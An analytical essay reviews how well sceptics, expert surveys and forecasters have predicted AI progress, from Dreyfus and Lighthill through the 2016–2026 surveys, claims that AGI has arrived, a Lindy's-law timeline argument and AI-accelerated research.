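Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers could handle simple association, such as memorising nonsense syllables, and simple formal systems, such as checkers. He thought they could make only a little progress with complex formal systems, such as chess and Go. He called everyday activities, such as using language and recognising varied patterns, "totally intractable".

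One of Dreyfus's arguments concerned betting on horses. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, but it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one with a fixed list would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus thought people manage because they keep these possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining each one.

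This was a good objection to programs that reason from written facts, as the builders of expert systems and Cyc later found. Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". But Dreyfus also concluded that progress on language and complex games would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Digital computers now handle both by running neural networks.

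Muehlhauser suggests that Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely, to mean one programmed with the methods of the time. That is a generous reading, because Dreyfus explicitly looked forward to "non-digital automata". In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, did distinguish the school that manipulated symbols from the one that simulated neurons.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) pointed out that Dreyfus had mistaken the difficulties of particular programs for limits on all programs, and had never asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity might do better. A chess program had also beaten Dreyfus. But Papert denied that AI was stagnating, two years after ALPAC had reported how little progress machine translation had made.

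Lighthill's 1973 forecast did better because he limited it to the next 25 years. He expected the most progress where researchers used detailed knowledge of a practical problem, and continued disappointment with general-purpose robots. He thought a general system that could learn and use a large body of knowledge was unrealistic before 2000. These predictions were broadly right. He also predicted that AI would split into separate fields. Specialists in vision, speech and robotics did drift apart, though neural networks later gave them a common method.

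Sceptics were generally better at predicting how long an obstacle would last than at explaining what it would take to remove it, because they were judging the methods they knew. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation was not close but wrong that it was impossible. McCarthy wrongly expected master-level chess to require abstract reasoning about patterns.

### Surveys since 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers in 2016. On average, they gave a 50 per cent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents were instead asked when every occupation could be automated, which should have had much the same answer, but they gave a 50 per cent chance within 122 years. The 77-year gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either estimate.

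The forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check. These are some of the dates by which respondents expected an even chance of success:

| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Not yet reliable in 2026 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | 2024 | No known demonstration |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
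| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Achieved in 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2059 | Proofs by 2026, often of problems people had chosen |

Researchers were too optimistic about robots and much too pessimistic about mathematics. In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam questions, while the best human scored 90. Researchers' forecast for the Putnam was 25 years too late, and their forecast for laundry was at least four years too early.

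*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked all 32 tasks after six and a half years. It estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to be possible by then, and that ten were. AI had progressed faster than expected in text and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

He also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and giving every task a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. Giving every task a 31 per cent chance, the share of tasks that turned out to be possible, would have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share beforehand, but the comparison indicates that the researchers were better at guessing the overall pace than at picking which obstacles would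 be overcome first.

Experts' predicted dates for human-level machines hardly changed at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which the date for an even chance of such machines was 2060. Researchers who had also answered in 2016 changed their date from 2062 to 2076, a few months before GPT-3 appeared. In a much larger survey in 2023, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The release of ChatGPT between those two surveys probably explains much of the change.

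Short-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best AI score was 40.7. They underestimated other results, expecting 62 per cent on a cybersecurity test where models reached 82, and $16 billion in combined annual revenue for three AI companies that were earning at a rate of $30.4 billion a year. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later, so accuracy over one year is little help in choosing between their long-term views.

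AI models can also come close to a year-end forecast within weeks. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts predicted the length of the software tasks that AI models would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

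### Whether general intelligence has arrived

A 2021 study by Carla Zoe Cremer drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine why they disagree about deep learning. The experts named weaknesses, including poor generalisation and planning, but disagreed about whether these were permanent. Some thought larger networks and more data would remove them, while others thought deep learning lacked something essential.

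In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most things people can. But in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

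Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, but 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which both test practical work. The lower scores hardly matter under an older meaning of "AGI". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because users could ask them to do almost anything, even if the models did it badly. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet to learn.

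The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a stricter definition, which requires an AI system to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and to cost no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and in that case expected it in 2050. Astra seems not to meet this definition, because its best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 19 times as much as paying a person to complete the games.

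Huang and Brockman therefore haven't shown that the 76 per cent were wrong. It is also unclear what would show this, because Astra is not just a larger version of an older model. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning was still new when the survey came out, and some respondents may not have counted it as a current approach.

### When a first success is a first step

Mitchell describes four common mistakes behind overconfident predictions. People assume that what is easy for them will be easy for machines, that intelligence is separate from the body, and that a program called "understand" must understand something. They also mistake success on a narrow task for progress towards general intelligence, which Dreyfus called the *first-step fallacy*.

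This rule predicts the early history well. The Georgetown translation demonstration did not lead to good translation, and Deep Blue's method was of little use outside games like chess. But Mitchell's examples also include the description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". That description has held up well, because later transformers trained to predict text became the basis for models that write software and prove theorems.

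The rule would be more useful if people could tell the two kinds of success apart in advance. If the same system can do tasks nobody designed or trained it for, as GPT-3 could, that is a better sign than steady improvement. Chess programs gained strength with every extra ply of search for decades and still could only play chess. General methods can still fail, as the General Problem Solver did, but this test would have separated GPT-3 from Deep Blue when they were new.

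*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that AI researchers are good at overcoming obstacles and will probably overcome the remaining ones. Its examples are image recognition, Go and conversation, all obstacles that researchers have overcome, so they can't show how often researchers fail. Its prediction about long-term planning in video games has held up, at least on ARC-AGI-3, but catastrophic forgetting has remained an obstacle since 1989.

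### The nine-year rule

In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI may not be far off even if it needs an idea as important as the transformer. He calculated a 25 per cent chance that such an idea will appear within three years, using *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again.

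The rule assumes that today is a random moment in the life of the present approach. Let f be the fraction of that life that has already passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the approach is t years old, its whole life will be t/f years. It will last more than another x years only if t/f is greater than t + x, which means f must be less than t/(t + x). So:

P(wait longer than x) = t/(t + x)

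The transformer was nine years old in 2026. For x = 3, the chance of a longer wait is 9/12, or 75 per cent, which leaves 25 per cent for a successor within three years. The same formula gives other dates for other choices:

| Chance that a successor has appeared | Transformer (9 years old) | Deep learning (16 years old) | Long reasoning (2 years old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years | 8 months |
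| 50% | 9 years | 16 years | 2 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years | 6 years |

Alexander quotes the short waits, but the rule gives an equal chance that nothing will replace the transformer for 27 years. The result also depends on what counts as a paradigm. His list of landmarks includes long reasoning, which appeared in 2024, and counting from then makes a successor seem imminent.

The rule is also hard to disprove, and of little help in planning, because it is compatible with both short and long waits. His list dates multi-layer networks to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. In 1976, when multi-layer networks were nine years old, the rule would have given a 25 per cent chance of a successor within three years and a 21 per cent chance that one would take at least 34 years, which is how long it took.

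The more serious problem is that a new paradigm might not remove the obstacle in question. If half of such paradigms would be enough for AGI, the 25 per cent falls to 12.5 per cent. New ideas have also usually taken time to succeed. Alexander replies that ChatGPT came five years after transformers mostly because companies had to scale up, and that they now have the computers. That is a good reply for an idea that needs only computing power, but a weaker one for an idea that needs data nobody has collected, as is probably the case for the robots that LeCun compares with a cat.

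Still, Alexander argues only that needing a new paradigm is no reason to assume AGI is in the distant future, and Astral Codex Ten's calculation is enough to support that. It can't provide a reliable date, because its only information about AI is the age of one idea.

### When AI helps with the research

Past delays may be a poor guide to future ones if AI now speeds up research, which few researchers expected so soon. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for automating the job of an AI researcher was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe and 124 years among those who had studied in North America. AI already does part of that job but hasn't fully automated it yet.

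How much this helps is disputed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

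A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The two companies may use AI differently, and they measured progress in different ways. Anthropic's figure also covers only well-specified tasks, where a model can easily check its own work. METR is an outside group, so its result is better evidence that a large speed-up is possible, but it would be rash to apply it to the whole field.

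Even doubling the speed of research would not halve every delay. If an obstacle would once have taken ten years to overcome, with half spent on research and half on waiting for data or equipment, the total would fall to seven and a half years. Obstacles that depend mostly on ideas and software experiments could be overcome much sooner than the historical record would lead one to expect. Robots, however, still have to be built and sent into people's homes to collect data, and faster research would do little to shorten the time they need to fold a towel.
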